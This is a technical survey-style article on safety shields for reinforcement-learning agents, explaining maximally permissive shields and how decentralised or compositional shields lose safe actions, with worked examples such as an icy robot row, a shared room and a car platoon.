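# Measuring the permissiveness lost when safety shields are built in parts

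## Shields, and why they are built in parts

A shield is a filter that stops a reinforcement-learning agent from taking actions that could lead to a safety violation. Engineers compute it in advance from a model of the agent's surroundings and a statement of what must never happen, and they run it both during training and in service. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the technique to learning agents from earlier work on ordinary control systems. For a system with many variables or many agents, the computation often does not finish, so researchers compute several smaller shields and run them together. The combination is still safe, but it may forbid actions that one large shield would allow. This makes it less permissive, meaning that it leaves less safe behaviour available.

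### Rewards, safety and a game against the environment

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. Its usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step t the agent observes the state, picks an action, arrives in a new state and collects a reward r_t. It tries to learn a policy, a rule for picking actions, that makes the expected return as large as possible:

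return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29. The agent starts without knowing P or R, so it has to learn what actions do by trying them. Some of those trials may be disastrous.

An obvious way to discourage disasters is to give them a large negative reward. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) tested this with pairs of agents on four small grid maps, raising the penalty for collisions step by step. With a basic learning algorithm, higher penalties could not guarantee collision-free runs, and on two of the maps the agents learned to give up on reaching their targets.

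Shielding specifies safety separately from the reward. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. In the simplest case, the system must stay within a set of safe states. Rules that depend on the past, such as "a valve that opens stays open for at least three seconds", can be written the same way if the state also records how long the valve has been open.

A shield that blocked only the actions leading straight into an unsafe state would act too late. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake while it can still stop in time. To find the last point at which the controller can act, one turns the MDP into a safety game between the controller and the environment. The controller picks an action, and the environment then picks any outcome with a non-zero probability, however small. The game otherwise ignores the probabilities. The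 controller wins if the play never enters an unsafe state, and the winning region is the set of states from which it can guarantee this whatever the environment does.

A small example shows the computation. A robot moves along a row of five cells. Cells 1 and 2 are level floor, cells 3 and 4 are an icy slope, and cell 5 is a pit. When the robot backs up on the ice, its wheels may grip, or they may slip and let it slide down one cell.

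| Cell | "Back" leads to | "Forward" leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (floor, against a wall) | 1 | 2 |
| 2 (floor) | 1 | 3 |
| 3 (ice) | 2 or 4 | 4 |
| 4 (ice) | 3 or 5 | 5 |
| 5 (pit) | unsafe | unsafe |

The computation starts with every cell that is not itself unsafe, W₀ = {1, 2, 3, 4}. At each step, it keeps only the cells that have at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in the current set.

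- Cell 4 goes first, because "forward" ends in the pit and "back" might. That leaves W₁ = {1, 2, 3}.
- Cell 3 goes next, because both of its actions can lead to cell 4. That leaves W₂ = {1, 2}.
- Cell 2 stays, because "back" leads to cell 1 for certain, and cell 1 stays too. W₃ equals W₂, and the computation stops.

This set is a fixed point, meaning that the rule no longer changes it, and it is the winning region. The shield allows an action exactly when all its outcomes lie in the winning region, so it allows both actions in cell 1 but only "back" in cell 2. It blocks "forward" in cell 2 although the pit is three cells away and a robot with good grip could climb back out. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) concede that this worst-case view, which an absolute guarantee requires, can be overly conservative.

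Alshiekh and colleagues work through a more realistic case, a 100-litre water tank whose valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres per second could then fill the tank. The fixed-point computation produces this 93-litre limit, which is not written in the specification.

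### Why a shield offers a set of actions

An ordinary strategy gives one action for each state. "Always go back" is a winning strategy for the robot, but it is useless because the robot then stays against the wall forever. A multi-strategy gives a set of allowed actions for each state and leaves open which of them is taken. The robot's shield is a multi-strategy: {back, forward} in cell 1 and {back} in cell 2. The literature has several names for multi-strategies. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses "nondeterministic strategy", and *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) uses "permissive policy".

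A shield has to be a multi-strategy because whoever computes it does not know which safe action earns the most reward. In the water tank, the heater's energy use depends on the water level in some unknown way, and the learner has to find out how. The shield should block only dangerous actions, a requirement that Alshiekh and colleagues call minimum interference. A shield that allowed only "back" in both cells would be as safe as the one above, but it would violate this requirement and leave the learner nothing to learn. In a game like this one, where the controller knows the state, there is a single safe shield that allows the most, called the maximally permissive shield.

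### Before the choice or after it

A shield can be attached in two places. One is before the agent's choice, where the shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to pick from, often called a mask. This requires a learning algorithm that accepts a mask. Koenighofer and colleagues note that masked versions of several common algorithms exist, including Proximal Policy Optimization and Deep Q-learning.

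A shield placed after the agent's choice lets a safe action through and replaces an unsafe one. This works with any learner, even one whose policy is already fixed, but the designer must decide what the agent should learn about a blocked action. Alshiekh and colleagues offer two rules. The designer can give the blocked action a negative reward, so that the agent learns to avoid it without suffering the consequences. Alternatively, the designer can credit the blocked action with the reward the replacement earned, but then unsafe choices can end up in the final policy. Under either rule, the shield has to stay on after training.

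In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) train agents twice when the shield blocks an action, once on the safe action that the system executed instead and once on the blocked action with a penalty added to the reward. The choice of replacement action also matters. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library that connects shields to standard learning tools and lets the user choose the replacement, which may be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the safe action that the agent values most. The library also supports shields that tolerate some risk. These allow an action if the probability of a later violation, assuming the safest possible play from then on, does not exceed a chosen threshold.

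### What one large shield costs to compute

Solving a safety game takes time proportional to the size of its graph, which grows exponentially with the number of variables and agents. A system with k variables that take m values each has mᵏ states, so each new variable multiplies the number of states by m. Similarly, n agents with b actions each have bⁿ joint actions, where a joint action is the combination of actions that all agents take in the same step.

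In the car platoon example of Brorholt and colleagues, cars drive in a line. The environment controls the front car, and an agent controls each of the others, choosing once a second to accelerate by 2 m/s², brake by 2 m/s² or hold its speed. Speeds run from −10 to 20 m/s. The safety property requires every gap between neighbouring cars to stay above 0 and below 200 metres. With gaps in whole metres and speeds in steps of 2 m/s, two cars have about 51,000 combinations of speeds and gap. Three cars have about 162 million, and each further car multiplies the count by roughly 3,200.

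Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a single, monolithic shield for three cars (papers on multi-agent systems usually call this a centralised shield). They stopped after 12 hours, with less than 3 percent of the computation done. When they cut the maximum gap from 200 to 50 metres, the monolithic shield took 78 minutes to compute. A shield built in parts, with one part for each controlled car, took 3 seconds, about 1,500 times less. For the full 200-metre range, the part for one car took 6.5 seconds, and because all the controlled cars are alike, they used copies of it for a platoon of ten.

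That last step makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because identical agents are a favorable case. Their second model, a chemical plant with ten production units, is less uniform and needed two kinds of local shield. Synthesis still took under a second, whereas they judged a monolithic shield infeasible.

Other groups have had the same problem. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a monolithic shield for more than two agents on their grid maps, and the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes the growth of the joint state space as the main challenge for teams of robots. The problem is worse when an agent cannot observe the full state. Carr and colleagues explain that its shield then has to track every set of states the agent might be in, and N states have 2ᴺ − 1 non-empty subsets.

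Better tools can handle more states, but there is still a limit. Koenighofer and colleagues report shields for environments with billions of states, helped by dropping every feature irrelevant to safety. But on the grid above, a platoon of four cars already has more than 500 billion states.

### The main designs

The two reasons to split a shield are computing time and communication. A monolithic shield for several agents has to know what all of them are about to do at every step, and robots or cars often have no channel fast enough for that. Composed designs, which assemble a shield from parts, differ in which of the two problems they address.

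ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divide the state space into regions, and each part of their factored shield monitors one region, such as a three-by-three block of a grid map, and the agents in it. An agent that crosses a border requests to leave one part and join the next. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) uses shields that merge when agents come close and split again when they separate. Carr and colleagues also divide the state space, but for a single agent with limited sight, and their sub-shields share information about where the agent might be.

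Decentralised shields give each agent its own part, which works without communication while the system runs. Melcer and colleagues compute a monolithic shield and then split it, so their method saves no synthesis time. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, also start from a global shield and project it onto what each agent can observe.

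Brorholt and colleagues build a separate shield for each car in the platoon instead of one monolithic shield. A car in the middle cannot stop the car behind from running into it, so it has no safe shield on its own. Each car's shield therefore assumes that the car behind will keep its distance, which the shield of the car behind enforces. Such assumptions must follow a fixed order, with no two agents relying on each other. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) removes this restriction by checking the whole set of assumptions at once.

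Adalat and colleagues also give the smallest example of what a split can lose. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe. A monolithic shield allows the other three. If each agent's mask has to be safe against anything the other might do, each agent can choose only 0, which leaves (0, 0) as the one permitted joint action. If the reward favours (1, 0), the team loses its best move even though that move is safe. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that a monolithic shield may permit more than their local ones. Splitting the shield cut the time from 78 minutes to 3 seconds, but they did not measure the difference in permissiveness in the platoon.

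## Maximally permissive shields and when none exists

To measure how much permissiveness a composed shield loses, we need to know how much a safe shield could allow. For a pure safety property, this maximum is well defined because one safe shield allows everything that any other safe shield allows. Such a shield may not exist if the agent must also reach a goal, or if the safety property permits a small probability of failure.

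### One best shield for pure safety

Let W be the winning region of a safety game. A shield counts as safe if every play that starts in W and follows the shield avoids the unsafe states forever. The candidate for the best shield, M, follows the rule already used for the robot on the ice:

M(s) = {a : every possible successor of s under a lies in W}

M always leaves the agent at least one action, because the fixed-point computation keeps a state in W only if one of its actions is certain to lead into W. M is also safe, because a play that starts in W and follows M stays in W, which contains no unsafe state.

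Any action that M blocks has a possible outcome s′ outside W, and the environment can choose that outcome. By the definition of W, the controller cannot guarantee safety from s′. If another shield N allowed the action, some play that follows N would therefore reach an unsafe state, and N would not be safe. So M allows every action that any safe shield allows. M is the only safe shield that does this, because two such shields would each allow everything the other allows and would therefore be identical.

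The argument still holds if N remembers the whole history of the play, because it depends only on where the blocked action leads. M needs only the current state, so memory adds no permissiveness here. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) give a proof along these lines in *Permissive strategies*. The computation takes time proportional to the number of edges in the game graph, according to Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023) in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*.

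It also follows that the union of two safe shields is safe. Both allow only actions that M allows, so their union does too, and an agent stays in W no matter when it switches between them. Brorholt and colleagues obtain the most permissive shield as the union of all safe shields.

The union is safe only because the definition requires safety from every state in W. If it required safety from just one starting state, the union of two safe shields could be unsafe. For example, the robot on the row of cells might start in cell 1, against the wall. One shield allows only "back" in cell 1, so the robot never reaches cell 2, where the shield allows "forward". Another allows "forward" in cell 1 and only "back" in cell 2. Each shield keeps the robot safe, but their union lets it take two steps forward onto the ice.

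### Reaching a goal eventually

Suppose a robot at a door must eventually go through it. At each step it can wait, which changes nothing, or go. For any number n, let Sₙ be the shield that allows up to n waits and then only "go". Each Sₙ guarantees that the robot gets through. But after k waits, Sₖ₊₁ still allows one more, so the union of all these shields allows "wait" at every step and lets the robot wait forever.

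This example has no best shield, or even one that cannot be improved, because Sₙ₊₁ always allows more than Sₙ. A shield without memory is more restrictive still, since it has to block waiting altogether.

A requirement of this kind is called a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen. A run that violates it looks acceptable at every finite moment. A shield decides from a finite history, so if it allows every finite part of an infinite run, it allows the whole run. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (Majumdar and Schmuck, 2020) describes a similar case from supervisory control, the branch of engineering that studies how to disable events in a process. The supervisor must eventually disable a certain loop, so it has to commit to a fixed number of repetitions, but it can choose any number.

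They contrast this with processes that terminate, where a unique maximum exists. There the supervisor only has to keep a final state reachable at all times. A robot that has waited a thousand times can still go through the door, so under this weaker requirement a shield never needs to block waiting.

Bernet and colleagues proved that the problem in the door example is general. Suppose an infinite path stays inside the winning region but loses. For each finite initial piece of the path, the controller can win by following that piece and then switching to a strategy that wins from where the piece ends. A best strategy would have to allow all of these combined strategies, so it would allow every finite initial piece of the losing path, and therefore the path itself. A best strategy can therefore exist only if every path that stays inside the winning region wins. In that case the controller only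 has to stay in the region, so the game is effectively a safety game.

### Covering the memoryless strategies

A maximally permissive strategy usually doesn't exist, so Bernet and colleagues use a weaker condition. They work with parity games, in which each state has a number and the controller wins an infinite play if the smallest number that appears infinitely often is even. In the door example, the state at the door would have the number 1 and the state behind it 2. Parity games can express every requirement on infinite runs that a finite automaton can check. Bernet and colleagues call a strategy permissive if it allows every play that any memoryless winning strategy allows. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state.

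One of their examples has three states, L, R and D. L and R carry the number 2, and D carries 1. The controller can move from L to R or D, from D only to R, and from R to L or back to R. Circling through L, D and R forever loses, because the number 1 keeps recurring. A memoryless strategy can prevent this by forbidding either the move from L to D or the move from R to L. These are two maximal memoryless strategies, and neither contains the other. A strategy with memory can cover both by letting the play pass through D once and then blocking the move from L to D. A strategy that permits five passes allows more, and the limit can always be raised, so there is no largest strategy with memory either.

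The general method turns the parity game into a safety game by adding counters, one for each odd number p:

- A visit to a state that carries p raises the counter for p by one and sets the counters for all larger odd numbers to zero.
- A visit to a state with an even number sets the counters for all larger odd numbers to zero.
- The limit of each counter is the number of states that carry p. A counter already at its limit passes the increase on to the counter for the next smaller odd number. If the counter for 1 is also full, the play overflows.

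The controller now has to avoid overflow, which is a pure safety property, so the enlarged game has a maximally permissive strategy. Avoiding overflow guarantees a win in the original game, because an odd number that kept recurring with nothing smaller in between would eventually push the counters past their limits.

The enlarged game also preserves every play of every memoryless winning strategy. If such a play visited the same state with odd number p twice, with no smaller number in between, the strategy would allow it to repeat that loop forever, and the controller would lose. The play therefore visits each state numbered p at most once between visits to smaller numbers. Its total visits to these states can't exceed the number of such states, which keeps it within the limits. The enlarged game can be exponentially larger than the original, but the algorithm of Bernet and colleagues stores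 only one setting of the counters for each state.

The resulting strategy can still be quite restrictive. At the door, only one state has the number 1, so the limit is 1 and the construction permits no waiting. With a limit of 10, it would permit nine waits. Both versions satisfy the definition of "permissive", which only sets a minimum that a strategy must cover, so the designer can choose how much more to permit.

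Others keep a maximally permissive strategy by changing what counts as a strategy. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck use templates, which are conditions on the whole infinite run, such as "if the robot is at the door infinitely often, it goes through infinitely often". In the door example, this template captures every winning strategy, with no limit on how long the robot waits. Their templates are not maximal for all parity games, but they say that more elaborate templates from earlier work capture every winning strategy. Baier, Klein and Klüppelholz (2011), in *A Compositional Framework for Controller Synthesis*, also introduced a richer notion of strategy that generates whole decision functions.

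Composition is part of the motivation for maximal permissiveness. As *Compositional Synthesis and Most General Controllers* explains, engineers who build one controller for each objective in turn need each one to be as permissive as possible. Otherwise, an early controller may remove behaviour that a later objective requires.

A template is harder to enforce than a mask, however, because no single wait violates it. The shield in *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) therefore shifts the agent's action probabilities towards actions that make progress, rather than blocking waiting outright. The user can adjust the size of this shift while the system runs.

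### Safety up to a probability

Guarding against the worst case may block nearly everything, so designers may prefer to require only that the probability of ever reaching a bad state stay below some threshold ν. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that under this looser requirement there is no longer a single best shield, even in tiny models without loops.

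Their shields are more general than a mask. At each step the shield receives the history of the current run and the agent's proposed choice, which may be a probability distribution over actions. It either passes the choice on or replaces it. A shield allows a policy if it never changes any of that policy's choices. Heck and colleagues then define two guarantees:

- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the behaviour that results under the shield is safe, meaning that it reaches a bad state with probability at most ν.
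- **Strong permissiveness:** the shield allows every safe policy.

At ν = 0, the classical shield M has both. For every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield has both.

In the version for ν = 0.5, the first step takes the agent to state s₁ or s₂ with probability 0.5 each. In either state it can choose a harmless action or a fatal one, and the run then ends.

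| Policy | Choice in s₁ | Choice in s₂ | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fatal | harmless | 0.5 |
| B | harmless | fatal | 0.5 |
| Mixture | fatal | fatal | 1 |

Policies A and B are both safe at this threshold, so a strongly permissive shield has to allow both. It must therefore let the fatal action through in s₁ for A and in s₂ for B. But a run that reaches s₁ never visits s₂, so its history doesn't show what the agent would have done there. The shield cannot distinguish A from the mixture in s₁, or B from the mixture in s₂. If it allows A and B, it also allows the mixture, which always ends in disaster.

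The same construction works for stricter thresholds. For ν = 0.1, let the first step lead to s₁ and s₂ with probability 0.05 each, directly to disaster with probability 0.05, and otherwise to a harmless end. Policies A and B each have a total risk of exactly 0.1, while the mixture has a risk of 0.15.

Heck and colleagues call this effect history mixing and prove that it applies to every shield. A shield that allows a set of policies also allows any policy whose possible histories could each have come from a policy in the set. Mixing does no harm at threshold 0, because a policy is then safe exactly when each of its possible runs is safe, and one can check each run separately. At a positive threshold, safety depends on a sum over all runs, but the shield observes only one.

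Memory can solve some problems with thresholds, but not this one. In another of their examples, the agent passes through three states. In each of the first two it can take a risky action, with a 10 percent chance of disaster, or a harmless one. The last state carries a 10 percent risk whatever the agent does. With ν = 0.2, one risky action is acceptable (total risk 0.19), but two are not (0.271).

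The risk-tolerant shields in Pranger and Könighofer's library, which judge each action separately, would compute a risk of 0.19 each time and allow both risky actions. A shield with memory can block the second risky action after the first, and for agents that do not randomise it can allow all the safe policies. Memory helps here because both risks lie on the same run. In the example with s₁ and s₂, the risks lie on different runs, so no record of the current run covers both.

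### Many maximal shields in place of one

A shield can still meet a weaker requirement, which Heck and colleagues call saturated permissiveness, if no safe shield allows all the policies it allows and at least one more. A saturated shield meets this requirement and is also strongly safe. It is maximal in the sense that allowing any more policies would make it unsafe, but it need not allow every policy that other safe shields allow.

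The example with s₁ and s₂ has infinitely many saturated shields. One allows the fatal action in s₁ and blocks it in s₂, and another does the reverse. Since agents may randomise, a shield can also allow the fatal action with probability up to p in s₁ and up to 1 − p in s₂, for any p between 0 and 1. The total risk is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. None of these shields allows everything that another allows.

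Heck and colleagues prove that every model has at least one saturated shield at any threshold for which a safe policy exists. The proof uses the axiom of choice, except for models without loops. Its key step is to show that the union of a sequence of ever more permissive safe shields is also safe. If the union allowed an unsafe policy, that policy's risk would exceed the threshold within some finite number of steps. Only finitely many choices matter up to that point, so some shield in the sequence would already allow them all and be unsafe itself. This argument fails for the robot at the door, where the violation cannot be detected within any finite number of steps. In that example, every safe shield can be made more permissive, so none is maximal. Under probabilistic safety, maximal shields do exist, but there are many of them and no single best one.

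Two other shields mark the limits of this family. Both make an assumption about the runs that did not happen. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on them. It keeps a running total of the risk the agent has chosen to take:

incurred risk = Σₖ Pr(history up to step k) × (Q(sₖ, dₖ) − V(sₖ))

Here V(s) is the lowest achievable probability of disaster from state s, and Q(s, d) is the probability of disaster if the agent makes choice d in s and then plays as safely as possible. The shield allows a choice if the total stays within ν − V(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state. In the example, the fatal action in s₁ adds 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, which equals the limit of 0.5. The same holds in s₂, so the optimistic shield allows the mixture and the agent always meets disaster. The pessimistic shield uses the worst case for the other runs, so it blocks the fatal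 action in both states. This is safe but rules out policies A and B.

The optimistic shield allows every safe policy, and it is the smallest shield that contains all the saturated ones. The pessimistic shield allows only policies that every saturated shield allows. Heck and colleagues conjecture that the pessimistic shield allows all such policies.

To build a safe shield between these limits, they start with one that allows only the safest actions, then add other choices one at a time, keeping each only if the shield remains safe. The order of additions affects the final shield. If they add the fatal action in s₁ first, they cannot later add the one in s₂, and vice versa. Adding choices in the middle of a run can also be unsafe, because the shield would allow the fatal action in s₁ on some runs and in s₂ on others, which together make up the mixture. Their online version therefore updates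 the shield only between runs.

### Which shield to measure against

For a pure safety property, every safe composed shield allows a subset of the actions that M allows, so the loss in each state is the set of actions that M allows and the composed shield blocks. Different splits can use the same M as their reference. This holds even though there is no single best decentralised shield, because M allows everything that a controller with full knowledge of the state could safely allow.

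The reference must still come from the same model and the same safety property. Brorholt and colleagues computed a monolithic shield for three cars with gaps capped at 50 metres. That shield blocks actions leading to wider gaps that the 200-metre property permits, so it would be a poor reference for local shields built for the full range.

With a probability threshold, the measured loss of permissiveness depends on which shield is the reference. Suppose a composed shield allows the fatal action in s₂ and blocks it in s₁. It has lost nothing relative to the saturated shield that makes the same choice, but it has lost policy A and gained policy B relative to the one that makes the opposite choice. Using the optimistic shield as the reference would overstate the loss, because it allows combinations that no safe shield can allow.

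Liveness properties are worse still, because the gap between two shields can grow without limit. A shield that lets the robot wait three times at the door allows seven fewer waits than one that allows ten, and 97 fewer than one that allows a hundred. Giving each blocked action a numerical penalty would make any two shields comparable, but there may still be no best one. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) note in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* that in games with probabilities, a memoryless strategy with the lowest penalty may not exist.

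## How building a shield in parts removes safe actions

The maximally permissive shield M evaluates each joint action as a whole, uses the full state, and tracks everything its rules refer to. The parts of a composed shield usually lack at least one of these advantages, and then they have to block some actions that M allows. A small example shows most of these losses.

### Agents that choose at the same moment

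Suppose n agents stand outside a room with space for one. At each step, every agent chooses "wait" or "enter", and the step is safe if at most one enters. Any agent that enters comes out before the next step. A monolithic shield allows n + 1 joint actions, because either everyone waits or one of the n agents enters alone.

If each agent has its own mask and the agents cannot communicate, the set of allowed joint actions is the Cartesian product of the masks, so it contains every combination of individually allowed actions. If two masks contained "enter", two agents could enter together, so at most one mask can contain it.

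| Shield | Masks | Joint actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | none, it judges the joint action | n + 1 |
| Masks safe against every teammate choice | {wait} for every agent | 1 |
| One agent has priority | {wait, enter} for that agent, {wait} for the others | 2 |

Adalat and colleagues call the masks in the second row unilateral. Their example with the choices 0 and 1 is the case n = 2. No set of masks keeps more safe joint actions here than giving one agent priority, but that still loses n − 1 of the n + 1 safe joint actions, so the loss grows with the number of agents.

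There are n ways to give priority, and none is better than another. Giving agent 1 priority allows it to enter alone and blocks agent 2 from entering alone, while giving agent 2 priority does the reverse. Neither shield can be extended, so there is no single best decentralised shield, although there is a single best monolithic one. The union argument that produced M fails for masks because merging the two shields' masks gives both agents {wait, enter}, which lets them enter together. The union of the two sets of joint actions would be safe, but no masks can express it.

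All n priority solutions allow everyone to wait. More generally, an action that is safe whatever the teammates do can be added to any safe set of masks without making it unsafe. A safe set of masks that cannot be extended therefore allows every action the unilateral masks allow. Which other actions it allows depends on who gets priority.

### Splitting a monolithic shield step by step

The decomposition algorithm that Melcer and colleagues published in 2022 starts from a finished monolithic shield. For each state of the shield and each observation, it builds the masks as follows:

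1. List the joint actions that the monolithic shield allows.
2. Pick any one of them, and put each agent's part of it into that agent's mask.
3. Go through the agents in some order, and through each agent's other actions. For each action, form all the joint actions it would make possible, given the masks built so far.
4. Add the action if the monolithic shield allows all of these joint actions, and if the agents could still work out the shield's next state. Otherwise reject it.

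The second condition in step 4 matters only for shields with memory. Without it, the algorithm runs like this for three agents if it starts from the joint action in which everyone waits:

| Action considered | Joint actions to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: enter | (enter, wait, wait) | added |
| Agent 2: enter | (wait, enter, wait), (enter, enter, wait) | rejected, the second is unsafe |
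| Agent 3: enter | (wait, wait, enter), (enter, wait, enter) | rejected, the second is unsafe |

Agent 1 gets priority, which Melcer and colleagues call "right of way", only because the algorithm considered it first. If it had considered agent 2 first, agent 2 would have priority. But if the algorithm starts from (enter, wait, wait), agent 1 gets priority in any order, because its mask already contains "enter". In a comment in the algorithm, Melcer and colleagues suggest shuffling the agents each time, which lets different agents get priority in different states.

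The order in which the algorithm considers agents can also change how many joint actions the shield allows. Suppose there are two agents, and agent 2 can enter by a left or a right door. The shield allows two joint actions if the algorithm considers agent 1 first, but three if it considers agent 2 first, because agent 2 can then wait or use either door. Yang and Yoshida avoid the smaller result by always choosing a largest Cartesian set of safe joint actions. When several sets are equally large, as in the original example, their method still needs a fixed rule for choosing between them.

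In *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) describe a later method that lists all the possibilities before choosing one. It starts with masks that allow every action and goes through the unsafe joint actions one by one. If the current masks permit an unsafe joint action, the method splits them into several versions, each removing a different agent's part of that joint action. For two agents outside the room, the only unsafe joint action is (enter, enter), so removing "enter" from agent 1 or from agent 2 gives exactly the two priority solutions.

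The 2022 algorithm loses no safe actions if the monolithic shield is already Cartesian and the agents can always work out the shield's next state. If each agent had its own room, all combinations of actions would be safe, so every check in step 4 would succeed and the masks would end up complete in any order. Melcer and colleagues note that a monolithic shield is usually Cartesian wherever the agents are not competing, so these losses should be concentrated in states where agents compete for the same space.

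Even there, safe masks always exist as long as every agent knows the state of the system and of the shield. M allows at least one joint action in every state of the winning region, and a single joint action is a Cartesian set. In the worst case, the masks allow each agent only one action in each state, which is safe but leaves the agents nothing to learn.

### Variables that an agent cannot see

When an agent observes only some of the variables, its part of the shield needs a rule for which observations count as safe. Brorholt and colleagues give an example with two-bit states, all of which are safe except (1, 1). Agent 1 sees only the first bit. An ordinary projection keeps every value that occurs in some safe state, so it would keep both 0 and 1. But when agent 1 sees a 1, the hidden bit might also be 1. They therefore use a restricted projection, which keeps an observation only if every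 state that could produce it is safe, and so keeps only 0 in this example.

A two-agent version of the room example also shows that the restriction is necessary. Each agent has a bit that records whether it is inside the room. Both bits start at 0, and each agent can leave its own bit alone or set it to 1. With the ordinary projection, each local shield would let its agent set its bit. If both agents did so, the system would reach the unsafe state (1, 1). With the restricted projection, neither agent may ever set its bit, so the safe states (0, 1) and (1, 0) become unreachable.

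Hidden variables remove safe actions even when only one agent has a choice. An agent that cannot see whether the room is occupied must wait whether or not it is, while M allows it to enter an empty room. In general, an agent's mask for an observation can contain only actions allowed by its masks for all the states consistent with that observation.

This makes the choice of priority more important. Suppose agent 1 can see agent 2, but agent 2 cannot see agent 1. If agent 1 has priority when both are at the door, agent 2 always has to wait, because it cannot tell whether agent 1 is there. If agent 2 has priority instead, it can always enter, and agent 1 gives way only when agent 2 is there. So it is better for the agent that sees more to give way.

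A bad choice can leave an agent with no allowed action. Melcer and colleagues give an example with two states and two agents that have the same two actions. The agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in the other, but only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the designer fixes agent 1's action, agent 2 needs a different action in each state. Because agent 2 has the same observation in both, its mask is empty. If the designer fixes agent 2's action instead, agent 1 can adapt to the state and the shield works.

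Trying every combination of choices would take far too long, so their 2024 method uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for truth values satisfying a set of logical constraints. The solver picks one set of masks for each state so that the agent has at least one allowed action for every observation. The constraints do not require more than one, so the resulting shield may be much more restrictive than necessary.

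One remedy is to give each agent a safety property that it can check on its own. For a car in the platoon, this property concerns the gap to the car in front. The restricted projection then keeps everything that the ordinary one would keep.

Memory is another remedy, because earlier observations can rule out some of the possible states. In one environment in the 2024 paper, agents have momentum but observe only positions. Two successive positions reveal the velocity, so one step of history separates states that look identical. In another, each agent carries a flashlight that shows the other agent briefly and then has to recharge. If an agent has just seen the other one far away, the two cannot collide for the next few steps, so during those steps a shield with memory can allow moves that one without memory would have to block.

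Yang and Yoshida give an extreme example of this with two "blind" agents, whose observations never change. On their map, no shield based only on the current observation can keep the agents safe. Yang and Yoshida therefore specify a sequence of three safe arrangements that takes both agents to their targets, and each local shield keeps track of the current step. The agents arrive without colliding, but the shield leaves them little freedom to depart from this route. A wider view also helps. In random runs with three agents on a four-by-four grid, the shield could offer no safe action in 41.4 percent of runs with a view of one cell, but in only 2.2 percent with a view of two.

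It is often hard to tell whether such a loss is unavoidable. When agents observe different things, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a decentralised shield exists. Melcer and colleagues' method always finishes, but it sometimes fails to find a shield that exists.

### Shield memory that agents cannot follow

A shield for a rule that depends on the past, such as the three-second rule for the water tank, needs an internal state. If the agents can't communicate, each agent's part of the shield has to update this state on its own. Melcer and colleagues call a shield unambiguous if every part can do this without information about the other agents' actions.

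They illustrate the problem with several agents that each control one valve. The agents see how much water flows through every valve, but not whether the other valves are open. The flow varies randomly, and an open valve sometimes lets nothing through. An agent that sees no flow at another valve cannot tell whether that valve is closed, so it may not know which state the shield is in.

This is why step 4 of the 2022 algorithm has its second condition. The algorithm records which shield state follows each possible next observation. If an action would make two different shield states possible after the same observation, the algorithm rejects the action, even if it is safe.

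Suppose the room now has to stay empty for one step after each visit, and the agents' shared observation does not show whether anyone went in. The shield needs two internal states, "free" and "resting", which the agents cannot tell apart. If the algorithm starts from everyone waiting, it rejects "enter" for agent 1, because the next state could then be either free or resting. The resulting shield never lets anyone enter. If the algorithm starts from agent 1 entering, it rejects "wait" for the same reason, and agent 1 has to enter every second step. Each shield allows only one joint action in the free state, whereas a priority rule could safely allow two.

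Including the shield's memory in what the agents observe can avoid this loss. If each observation occurs in only one shield state, the shield is unambiguous. Removing duplicate states first also helps, because the algorithm would treat the copies as different states. For the grid maps of Melcer and colleagues, the synthesis tool produced 71,130 states. After the researchers removed duplicates and unreachable states, each observation belonged to a single state.

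Adalat and colleagues use a weaker condition, in which each agent only has to be able to work out its own mask, not the rest of the shield's state. This is enough to restore the lost action in the resting room. If agent 1 has priority, the other agents always wait, so they don't need to know whether the room is free. Only agent 1's mask changes, and agent 1 can keep track of it by remembering whether it went in.

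### Borders between regions

The factored shields of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues lose safe actions at the borders between regions. Within a region, they avoid the problem of independent choice because each part checks the joint action of all the agents there. If the room and everyone waiting outside lie in one region, the shield allows all n + 1 joint actions.

An agent can cross a border only if both the part it is leaving and the part it is entering approve the move. Otherwise, it takes the default action, which is to stay where it is.

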